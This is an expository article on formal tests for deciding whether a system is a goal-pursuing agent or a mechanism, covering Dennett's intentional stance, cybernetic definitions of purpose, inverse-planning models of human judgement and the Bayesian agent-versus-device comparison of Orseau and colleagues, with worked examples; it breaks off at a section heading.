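# Formal tests for telling agents from mechanisms

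## The question the tests try to answer

Formal tests of agency are procedures for deciding whether a system acts to achieve a goal or merely reacts to what happens to it. Most come from researchers in artificial intelligence and artificial life, who took up an older philosophical question about when it is reasonable to credit a thing with beliefs and desires. In this context, an *agent* is a system that an observer describes by the goal it pursues, and a *device* is one that an observer describes by how its outputs depend on its inputs, without mentioning a goal. Many objects can be described both ways, and the tests are meant to determine which description fits better.

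A falling stone, a thermostat and a chess program all obey the laws of physics, but assuming a goal helps us predict only some of them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three such cases. Supposing that a stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path, whereas Newton's laws do. For a thermostat, the mechanical rule "start heating when the room is colder than the setting" is about as short as the goal "keep the room close to the setting". The third case is the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal, winning at Go, fits in a few words. The goal is useful even though the network can play well without searching through future moves. A goal also helps us predict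 chess programs, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used one as his example when he set out the idea behind most of the tests.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. From what he called the physical stance, the player would use the laws of physics to calculate the move from the machine's electrical state, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player would ignore the hardware and follow the program, assuming that each part works as designed. Such a prediction fails when a part breaks, and Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

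The remaining option is the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as rational. The player ascribes goals to it (checkmate, winning pieces) and information (where the pieces stand, perhaps also the player's own weakness for trading knights for bishops), works out the best move given both, and predicts that move. People do this with animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its nerves or training.

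Intentional predictions are unreliable because they fail if the machine plays badly or if the player predicting its move cannot find the best one. But a prediction can be useful without identifying the exact move. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a typical chess position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and that narrowing the options to those few is already a large gain.

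In 1971 Dennett treated the question of when the intentional stance is justified as pragmatic. Someone playing against a computer can refuse to treat it as rational, and lose as a result. By 1981 he held the stronger view that if the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and across many situations, the system has beliefs and desires in the full sense, and there is no further fact to look for. Anyone may choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works on a given system is an objective matter. He later defended this claim by arguing that the patterns the stance picks out are real.

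An obvious worry is that everything will qualify as an agent. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If it is rational, it will stay put, and it does. Dennett answered that we learn nothing new from this prediction, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs to fit. Successful prediction is therefore not enough, and the intentional description has to beat some alternative. Dennett didn't specify in either essay which alternative it must beat or by how much. Much of the formal work consists of specifying these.

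Philosophers still disagree about how strongly predictive success supports the conclusion that a system is an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers a critic who grants that talk of goals is a handy shortcut for AI systems but insists that they are really just mechanisms. It replies that, on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of such talk is at least good evidence of real agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency only from outward behaviour is circular, because it makes behaviour the defining mark of agency. This objection won't trouble someone who agrees with Dennett that there is nothing more to find. The paper also objects that behaviour can mislead us about what goes on inside a system, which is harder to dismiss and is one reason some of the tests require experiments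 or an examination of internal states.

### Two earlier attempts

Three decades before Dennett's essay on the chess computer, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to give purpose a respectable scientific definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, a device meant to forecast where a plane would be when the shell arrived. The predictor was not a success, but the essay became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

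Rosenblueth and his colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and they put more weight on feedback. In a system with negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next, so signals from the goal limit any movement that would overshoot. A target-seeking torpedo works like this. A clock does not, because its hands aren't heading toward a final condition, even though people build clocks for a purpose. A cat chasing a mouse also predicts, which the torpedo need not do, and runs toward where the mouse is about to be.

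Some cases fit the definition poorly. A snake's strike is too fast to be corrected on the way, so the essay has to classify it as purposeful behaviour without feedback. It is also hard to say what error signal guides a chess program when it sacrifices its queen to force mate six moves later. One of the essay's observations has held up better. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the glass swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient's purpose is clear despite the failure, so a test that recognised only successful agents would miss cases like this one.

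In *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood*, the computer scientists Huhns and Singh wanted a test that a programmer could apply to software without knowing how it worked inside. Their test is to run a program alone, then add a second copy and see whether the first changes its behaviour. A slowdown caused by sharing a processor does not count. Programs that jointly track vehicles pass, because an added copy helps the others confirm or discard a suspected track. Mail daemons and spreadsheets fail. So do the web-searching "agents" of the period, because running two of them gives the user two copies of every document.

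Huhns and Singh offered this as a test that might be neither necessary nor sufficient, not as a definition. Their caution was wise, because the test detects sociability. Two chess programs playing on separate boards would ignore each other and fail, although we can predict each one very well by assuming it has a goal. Still, the basic method of changing the surroundings and watching for an appropriate response appears again below in a more general form.

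### What a formal test has to specify

A test must specify whether the observer sees only the system's actions or also its internal states, and what, if anything, the observer may change from outside. It must also specify which hypotheses it compares, because evidence can favor "it has a goal" only over some alternative, and whether its verdict is yes or no, a probability, or a score. All of these choices depend on a decision about where the system ends and its environment begins. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict is relative to choices of this sort.

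There are four main families of test. Orseau and colleagues compare descriptions of a system as an agent with descriptions of it as a device, and use its behaviour to calculate how probable each kind is. The causal test, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), counts a system as an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different consequences. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, which scores how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random choice does. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) checks whether a system's internal states can consistently stand for beliefs about a hidden world, and *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends this check to goals and actions.

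| Test | What the observer sees | What the observer may change | What competes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent against device | Inputs and actions | Nothing | Goals against input-output rules | A probability |
| Causal test | Responses to experiments | Variables and the rules that govern them | A policy that adapts against one that does not | Yes or no |
| MEG | A policy, or a record of actions | Nothing in the system, but the observer must be able to run other policies in its environment | A goal, pursued well or badly, against random choice | A score of zero or more |
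| Beliefs in internal states | Internal states and how inputs change them | Nothing | A consistent reading against none | Yes or no, for each proposed reading |

### The shared vocabulary, on three squares

Kenton et al. and MacDermott et al. both explain their ideas with the example of a mouse on a row of three squares, which also illustrates the mathematics the tests share. The mouse starts in the middle. A piece of cheese lies on the left or the right square with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and steps left or right.

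A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that gives the mouse's action in each situation. This mouse steps toward the cheese with probability 0.8. A *utility function* represents a goal by scoring outcomes, for example 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. The expected utility of the policy is its average score, here 0.8. A mouse that flipped a coin to choose would average 0.5. The optimal policy is to always step toward the cheese, which scores 1.

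An observer who does not know the policy has to work backwards from what the mouse does. Suppose it reaches the cheese in eight trials out of ten. The hypothesis "goes for the cheese with probability 0.8", fixed before the trials, gives that exact sequence of steps a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. Coin-flipping gives it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data is the *likelihood* of the hypothesis. Bayes' rule turns likelihoods into verdicts:

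P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The last factor on the top line is the prior probability, which the observer holds before seeing the data. The left-hand side is the *posterior probability*, which takes the data into account. If these are the only two hypotheses and each has a prior probability of one half, the posterior probability of the cheese-seeking hypothesis is 0.0067 / (0.0067 + 0.00098), or about 0.87.

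Likelihoods shrink quickly as data accumulate, so researchers usually work with their natural logarithms, which add where probabilities multiply. These log-likelihoods are measured in nats, and a perfect prediction would score 0. Over the ten trials, the cheese-seeking hypothesis has a log-likelihood of about −5.0 nats and coin-flipping has −6.9. Per step that is −0.50 against −0.69 (the logarithm of one half), so the cheese-seeking hypothesis predicts better by 0.19 nats.

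All this distinguishes a cheese-seeker from a coin-flipper, but not an agent from a device. "Wants the cheese and blunders one time in five" describes an agent, and "steps toward the side where it sees cheese and misfires one time in five" describes a device, but both give the same probability to every possible sequence of steps. Ten thousand more trials would therefore leave the odds between them unchanged from the priors. To decide between them, an observer needs something else, such as a higher prior for shorter descriptions or an experiment.

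Tasks that take several steps can be modelled as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a *reward function*, which is a utility function that assigns a value to each step. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. The usual goal is to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a cheese worth 1 on the first step is worth 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third, so it is better to reach the cheese sooner.

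In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the actor cannot see the state and receives only signals that depend on it. MacDermott and colleagues describe a second mouse, on a longer row, that doesn't know where it or the cheese is and can only smell which direction the cheese is in. Such an actor can keep a *belief*, a probability for each possible hidden state, and update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the smell points the right way three times in four. A mouse that starts undecided and smells cheese to the left should assign "left" a probability of 0.75, rising to 0.9 if it smells cheese to the left again. Its policy then takes the belief as input instead of the state.

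The remaining tool is the *causal graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. On the three squares, the side where the cheese lies affects both the mouse's step and whether it eats, and the step affects whether it eats. A causal model adds to the graph each variable's probabilities given its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that such a model also predicts the effects of *interventions*, which set a variable from outside. Any suitably external cause can do this, and according to the same encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability*, it need not be a human action. Forcing the step to the left is written do(step = left). Seeing the mouse step left raises the probability that the cheese is on the left from 0.5 to 0.8, but pushing the mouse left leaves it at 0.5, because the push cuts the arrow from the cheese to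 the step.

An experimenter can also intervene on the rule by which a variable responds to its causes. Kenton and colleagues give each such rule its own variable, called a *mechanism variable*. In their version the floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the opposite way with probability 0.75, then gives it enough trials to find out. A mouse that is after the cheese will learn to step away from it, and will eat in about three trials out of four. A mouse with a fixed reflex to step toward the cheese will keep doing so, and will eat in only about one.

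## How people tell agents from objects

People judge whether something has a goal from very little evidence, and without doing this mathematics. Psychologists study these judgements by showing people simple moving shapes with no faces or limbs, so that viewers have to rely mostly on the motion. A leading model of these judgements uses the tools introduced above, but it omits the possibility that there is no agent.

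### Shapes on a screen

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made 34 undergraduate women watch a film twice and asked them to write down what happened. The film lasts about two and a half minutes and shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. All but one of the women described living things, usually people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. In the usual version, two men fight over a girl, who escapes with one of them. The remaining student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but she once called the large triangle "he" and wrote that it broke through the walls after "finding no opening".

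Another 36 students were told to treat the shapes as people, and 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something close to it. A further 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two again saw human actions, though they disagreed much more about the story. In one version the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him. These two groups' answers are weaker evidence that people see agents unprompted, because the questions asked what "kind of a person" each shape was. The original 34 had no such hint, but Heider and Simmel had moved the cardboard figures by hand between exposures, so even these students were presumably picking up a plot the filmmakers had put there.

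Heider and Simmel themselves also described the scenes with words like "fight" and "chases", because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow. Describing AlphaGo's network by a goal has the same advantage over describing it by a list of numbers.

Other researchers have varied the motion to find what produces the impression. In a study of chasing by Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), viewers looked for one moving disc that was pursuing another among several distractors. They were worse at detecting the chase when the pursuer strayed far from a direct course towards its target. Viewers also don't spot a chase immediately in a crowded display. In the experiments reported in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each extra object slowed the search for a chase about twice as much as the search for objects of the same colour.

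Agents often don't move directly toward their goals. *Perceiving animacy through schematic intuitive physics* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a leashed dog that moves erratically while chasing a cat. People usually still see an animal chasing something. A rough grasp of physics would explain this, since it lets them account for the leash.

### Infants and the needless detour

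Infants make similar allowances for obstacles. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animated circle that repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a target. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The circle then either went straight to the target or jumped as before, with nothing in its way.

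Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. These infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen that movement many times. A control group that had watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way showed no such preference. Gergely and colleagues thought that telling agents from other things was too low a standard for crediting an infant with the intentional stance. They wanted evidence that the infant expects the most rational action in a situation it has not seen before.

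Later work supports the result. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review detour experiments with infants from 6 to 12 months old. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* includes a version with 24 infants aged 12 months, who again looked longer at an unnecessary detour. The data were about 324 times as probable if infants look longer at the detour as under the rival hypothesis (this ratio is the Bayes factor).

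It is less clear that the infants were thinking about a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) uses the question of why the chicken crossed the road to distinguish two kinds of explanation. "To get to the other side" explains the action by its outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to a mental state. According to the paper, one-year-olds explain actions by outcomes alone, and children later add beliefs and desires to these explanations. If so, people can recognise goal-directed behaviour before they have any theory of minds.

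### From a path back to a goal

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned this account of infants into a quantitative model. *Inverse planning* means inferring an actor's goals from its actions by assuming that the actor plans roughly rationally. Machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning.

The model starts from a known environment, described as a Markov decision process. In the experiments this was a grid with walls, on which a dot could stay put or move to any neighbouring square. Until the dot reached its goal, it incurred a penalty of 1 for staying put or moving along a row or column, and √2 for moving diagonally, so the best plan was the shortest path. The model also includes a list of candidate goals, each with a prior probability. In two of the experiments these were three places marked A, B and C.

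For each candidate goal, the model then calculates how good every available move would be. It assumes that the actor usually picks good moves but sometimes makes mistakes:

P(action | goal, environment) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the value of an action is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal after taking it. The number β sets how reliable the actor is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at a very high β it almost always makes the best move. Multiplying these probabilities along the path gives the likelihood of each goal, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

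P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Suppose the mouse from the three squares is now on one side of a wall, with cheese and water on the other. It can go through a gap in the wall or around the end. The water is 10 steps away by either route. The cheese is 8 steps away through the gap and 10 around the end. Let β be 1 and the two goals be equally probable at the start.

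A mouse that wants water has no reason to prefer either route, so it goes round the end with probability 0.5. A mouse that wants cheese would waste two steps by going round, and does so with probability e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻⁸), or about 0.12. If the mouse goes round, then

P(water | round) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) ≈ 0.81

The detour makes water about four times as likely as cheese to be the mouse's goal. The route the mouse took leads equally well to both, so the evidence comes from its not taking the shortcut through the gap in the wall. Without the gap, the mouse would have to go around the wall to reach either one, and the probability of water would stay at 0.5. That probability also depends on how competent the observer thinks the mouse is, rising from 0.65 when β is 0.5 to 0.97 when β is 2.

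Now suppose the mouse passes the wall and then turns towards the cheese, at a point where a wrong turn wastes two steps for either goal. If its goal cannot change, the probability that its goal is the cheese rises from 0.19 to 0.64. If there was instead a one-in-four chance that the mouse dropped its goal before the turn and chose again between the two, the probability rises to 0.73, because the earlier detour is weaker evidence of its current goal.

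### How well the model matches people

Baker and colleagues compared versions of the model that define a goal as a single fixed place, a place that may change along the way, or a final place with a possible stop before it. They also tried a simple rule that uses only the last move and takes the dot's goal to be whatever it just moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

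| Task | People | Fixed goal | Goal may change | Possible stop on the way | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the goals partway along a path | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Rate, in hindsight, the goal at an earlier point | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a path from a new starting point | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

When people rated goals partway along a path, the last-move rule predicted their ratings almost as well as the best model. This is less impressive than it looks, because all the models make similar predictions on most paths. Their predictions differ on paths like the mouse's. When the dot had gone round a wall with a gap in it and its latest move fitted A and B equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but the last-move rule rated them about the same. So people seem to use the whole path, including the shortcuts that the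 dot didn't take.

In the prediction task, people saw a dot take up to four paths to the same goal, then judged which of two new paths it would take. They expected the dot to make a stop if it had gone well out of its way to pass through the same spot from different starting points. A model with one fixed goal always predicts the direct route, and one with changing goals predicts more arbitrary changes. Because a long enough string of stops would fit any path, the successful model assigns a lower prior probability to a goal with a stop.

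Different versions matched people's ratings best in different tasks, which is a little awkward. Baker and colleagues suspected that people were choosing the kind of goal that best explained what they saw. To check, they ignored the ratings and calculated how probable the paths were under each version. In every task, the version that made the paths most probable also matched the ratings best.

### Beliefs and desires together

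In these experiments the dot could see everything, so the model did not need to represent the dot's beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a student leaves his office to find lunch and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected the Mexican truck to be behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so a model that considers only visible targets cannot reach this conclusion.

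The new model treats the student as an actor in a partially observable Markov decision process. For a single action the calculation is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The factors, from right to left, are the observer's prior, what the student can see from where he stands, how this changes his belief, and how he acts on the updated belief. Because desires and beliefs together produce the action, evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

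Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a version of the model where the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. In a version with no penalty for walking, they were 0.75 and 0.10.

A rule that used only the direction of motion, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, scored 0.62 for desires and 0.77 for beliefs. Its belief score was practically as good as the full model's, so the case for the full model on beliefs rests more on a second experiment, in which people watched someone search for lunch and inferred where three hidden food carts were. The motion rule needed 48 new weights for this and scored 0.61, while the full model scored 0.91.

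### Agents that aren't there

The impression of agency is hard to suppress. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum cite evidence that moving shapes produce it even in adults told not to interpret them in terms of minds. Heider and Simmel's students presumably didn't believe that a cardboard triangle could be angry, but they described it as angry. The film also illustrates a limit of passive observation. Because it is a recording, the triangle would keep struggling to leave the house even if someone could open the door for it, but a viewer who can only watch cannot discover this.

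Infants may treat an object as an agent because it responds to them or because it seems to interact with someone else. Beier and Carey (2013) concluded that separate mechanisms handle these two situations, and that the one for watching others is sensitive to context. Infants can also go by an object's appearance, such as whether it has a face. These cues are sensible shortcuts because most things that respond or have faces are animals, but a toy can also do both.

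People also differ in how readily they see social behaviour in shapes. Varrier and Finn (2026) used animations with precisely controlled visual features to measure the thresholds at which viewers perceived an interaction such as chasing or fighting. A preprint, Varrier and Finn (2025), reports that each person's pattern of responses is stable, so the differences between people are not just noise. The study measured perceived interaction, which is narrower than agency because a shape moving alone could still have a goal. Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the supernatural*, found that the perception of animacy from motion is related to people's spiritual experiences. If people's thresholds for agency vary in the same way, a formal test cannot simply take human judgement as the correct answer.

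The inverse planning models cannot show that something is not an agent, because they divide all the probability among goals and leave none for "no goal". If a draught blew a leaf round the end of the mouse's wall, the calculation would still give a probability of 0.81 that the leaf wanted water. This is true even of the last-move rule, because Baker and colleagues formulated it as a model of an actor whose goal may change after every step.

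The experiments presupposed agency too. The instructions for the maze studies described the dots as intelligent aliens. In the food-truck study, the researchers left five of the 78 scenarios out of the analysis because the student's behaviour did not fit a rational agent. That was reasonable for a study of which beliefs and desires people infer, but a test of agency would need to include such cases.

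Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum recognised the gap and sketched a two-level model to fill it. The upper level chooses among intentional action, the motion of an inanimate object, and the motion of a living thing without intentions. The lower level searches for the best specific explanation of that kind, such as a particular goal. They described the model as work in progress and reported no data for it. Orseau and colleagues later built a test with the same two levels, in which the alternative to an agent is a device.

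## Comparing an agent description with a device description

Three years before Orseau and colleagues, Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had already used Bayes' rule in a way that left room for "no goal", though for a different purpose. He wanted to know what preference utilitarianism, the ethical theory that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, would require in a purely physical world where nobody has marked out the agents in advance. His model world was a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Any pattern of cells might have preferences, so for each pattern he asked how probable each utility function was:

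P(utility function | pattern) = P(pattern | utility function) × P(utility function) / P(pattern)

The likelihood, P(pattern | utility function), is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximise that utility function would have picked this pattern. These probabilities must add up to 1 over all the patterns that could fill the same space, so if many patterns serve a goal equally well, each gets only a small share. Entropy, for instance, increases almost everywhere, and we don't usually say that a creature wants it to increase just because it increases nearby. The prior favours utility functions with short descriptions, which counts against goals made up to fit the pattern, like the ones Dennett gave his lectern. For a pattern with no real preferences, most of the probability should end up on constant utility functions, which amount to not caring what happens.

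MacDermott and colleagues note that Oesterheld did not commit himself to a specific model of how a goal produces behaviour, so nobody could apply his formula to a record of actions without adding one. The hypothesis "it doesn't care" is also a weak alternative to a goal, because it predicts nothing in particular, while plenty of things without goals are very predictable. Orseau and colleagues supplied a model of how agents behave, and described devices with hypotheses that also make predictions.

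### Two families of hypotheses

The test applies to a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. A device description is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. An agent description consists of a utility function, a model of the environment and an error rate, and the observer has to work out from these which outputs to expect.

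The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, and so takes an average over each family, giving each member a weight equal to its prior probability. Such an average is called a mixture:

M_device = sum over rules of P(rule) × P(outputs | inputs, rule)

M_agent = sum over goals of P(goal) × P(outputs | inputs, goal)

Orseau and colleagues give the two families a prior probability of one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

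P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Averaging matters because if the observer instead picked the best-fitting member of each family, the device family would always fit at least as well as the agent family, since some rule reproduces any record perfectly. In an average, that rule has little weight, because it shares the family's probability with a vast number of other rules that would have produced different records. A flexible family therefore scores poorly unless many of its members predict the record.

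This kind of test also assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start, as *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) points out. That paper instead examines how many ways we could interpret a given behaviour as an agent's.

To get definite numbers, Orseau and colleagues built a gridworld, a maze of square cells containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. A triangle moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to its context, meaning its last move and what is in the next cell in that direction (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). That makes 24 contexts, and there are about 280 trillion ways to assign one move to each. Described as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons.

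### The formulas

For each balloon, the observer first finds the best move or moves from every cell of the maze. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and one of the other moves with probability ε. A move that wastes two steps is as likely as one that wastes twenty, so this model is cruder than that of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, in which worse mistakes are rarer.

The observer doesn't know ε either, so the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1, all equally probable beforehand. The integral has an exact solution. If the triangle makes T moves, of which B were best for the goal, then

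P(moves | goal) = F / ((T + 1) × C(T, B))

C(T, B) is the number of ways to choose B moves out of T. The factor F accounts for ties. Each best move contributes 1/b to F, where b is the number of equally good best moves at that point, and every other move contributes 1/(4 − b). M_agent is the average of this likelihood over the four balloons.

The device formula treats each context separately. In every context the triangle has some unknown set of probabilities for its four moves, and the observer starts with all such sets equally probable. Averaging over them gives

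M_device = product over contexts of 3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

where n is the number of times the triangle was in that context, and n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of times it then made each of the four moves.

### Ten moves to the right

Suppose a system moves right ten times, always in the same context. It has four possible moves, and there are four equally probable goals. Only one goal lies to the right, so moving right is the single best move for that goal and a mistake for the other three.

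For the goal on the right, T and B are both 10, C(10, 10) is 1 and there are no ties, so the likelihood is 1/11. Each of the other three goals makes the record ten mistakes in a row and has a likelihood of less than two in a million, which we can ignore. The goal on the right has a prior of 1/4, so

M_agent ≈ 1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.0227

M_device = 3! × 10! / 13! = 6 / (11 × 12 × 13) ≈ 0.0035

P(agent | record) ≈ 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.0035) ≈ 0.87

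The device mixture gives the first move to the right a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and the eleventh 11/14, or 0.79. For an agent whose goal is on the right, the corresponding probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 11/12, or 0.92. Three of the agent side's four goals are wrong, which lowers its overall probability at first. It then catches up quickly because it has only an error rate left to estimate, while the device side has to estimate the probabilities of four different moves. The posterior probability of an agent is exactly 0.5 after one move, 0.58 after three, 0.87 after ten and 0.998 after a hundred.

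A puck sliding to the right across smooth ice would leave the same record and get the same 0.87. The 0.87 means that a list of four goals predicts these ten moves better than this particular family of rules does, which isn't hard to do in a single context.

### Results in the maze

The maze is a harder test for both descriptions. Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle themselves, much as Heider and Simmel moved their cardboard figures, so each path illustrates a kind of behaviour rather than coming from a system whose workings anyone could check. For each path they reported the negative log-likelihood under both mixtures, where lower is better. Each value is also the length, in nats, of the shortest code for the moves under that mixture. A one-nat advantage for either mixture multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

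| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changing goals, if agents may not do so | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Changing goals, if agents may do so | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
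| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

Guessing, with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four moves, gives a loss of 1.39 nats per move (the logarithm of 4), or 34.7 nats for the 25 steps of the circling path. The agent mixture has a higher loss than this, since going round and round is not a sensible way to reach any balloon. The device mixture's loss is only about half that of guessing. A loop of four cells would involve just four contexts, with about six visits to each. The device formula gives a loss of around 4.4 nats for six identical responses in one context, or nearly 18 nats for all four.

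The path that turns at walls is similar, though it looks more purposeful. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might want to say that the triangle is trying to avoid walls. Once we have the rule "turn if there is a wall ahead", this adds nothing, and avoiding walls was not one of the four goals anyway. The gap of 25 nats puts the odds at over 100 billion to one in favour of a device. (The paper prints a figure of 17.24 nats for this case, which doesn't match its own likelihoods. Even that would put the probability of an agent below one in ten million.)

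On the straight path to the magenta balloon, the agent description is favored by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to one. On the roundabout path, the odds are nearly 100,000 to one, even though the triangle takes 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. Blunders don't disqualify an agent, because the average over ε includes clumsy agents. We should want this, given cases like the patient who spills the water on its way to the mouth. The clumsy triangle's odds are higher than the efficient one's mainly because its longer path left more evidence, so we shouldn't read them as a sign of more agency. This accumulation of evidence is also why these posteriors tend to end up close to 0 or 1.

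The random path shows another way to misread the posterior. Orseau and colleagues report a probability of 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent, but both mixtures predicted the path worse than uniform guessing, which has a log loss of 138.6 nats over the hundred moves. Each family contains members that behave almost randomly, and each mixture loses a few nats before it favors them. The device mixture lost about 2.5 nats less, which was enough to produce the 0.92 because the posterior only compares the two hypotheses. An observer who looked only at that number might think the test had found a mechanism, so it is worth checking the likelihoods before trusting the posterior.

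### Agents that change their minds

On the remaining path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The formulas above allow each agent only one goal for the whole record, so much of the path counts as mistakes whichever balloon we choose, and the device description scores almost 28 nats better.

Orseau and colleagues therefore allowed for changes of goal, as people seem to, by means of a *switching prior*, a technique they borrowed from data compression. After step t, the observer updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule as usual, and then mixes it with the goal's starting probability:

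new probability = t/(t + 1) × (updated probability) + 1/(t + 1) × (starting probability)

In other words, there is a chance of 1/(t + 1) that the agent has dropped its goal and drawn a new one. That chance is one half after the first step and only 1 in 21 after the twentieth, so the longer a path goes on, the more surprising a change becomes. (The switching prior did not combine well with the exact average over ε, so for this path the researchers averaged over 50 fixed values instead.)

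For the same moves, the switching prior reduces the length of the agent description from 92.14 nats to 30.30. This makes it 34 nats shorter than the device description and reverses the verdict. The observer can also track the probability that each balloon is the goal as the triangle moves. The green balloon becomes the clear goal only after the triangle enters the middle corridor, because its earlier moves suit more than one goal.

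Each change of goal carries a penalty, which prevents an observer from making everything look like an agent by positing a suitable series of goals. A change at step 20 adds about ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4 nats, which is worthwhile if the new goal explains the next thirty moves. But guessing a move adds only 1.39 nats, so an observer who posited a new goal at every step would do far worse than one who guessed every move. If an agent never changes its goal, the switching prior adds at most ln(t + 1), or about 3.3 nats after 25 steps. Orseau and colleagues found that this prior made little difference to the other paths.

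The results agree with what most people would say about these paths. This is encouraging but not very strong support, because the researchers chose the paths to be clear examples. They suggested comparing the test with human judgements but did not do so in the paper. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also point out that Orseau and colleagues tried the test only in small gridworlds. Orseau and colleagues do describe an ideal version for systems of any kind, in which the observer considers every rule and every goal that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs higher priors. No one can compute this version exactly, and its results would depend on the choice of prior for devices.

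### Too few possible behaviours

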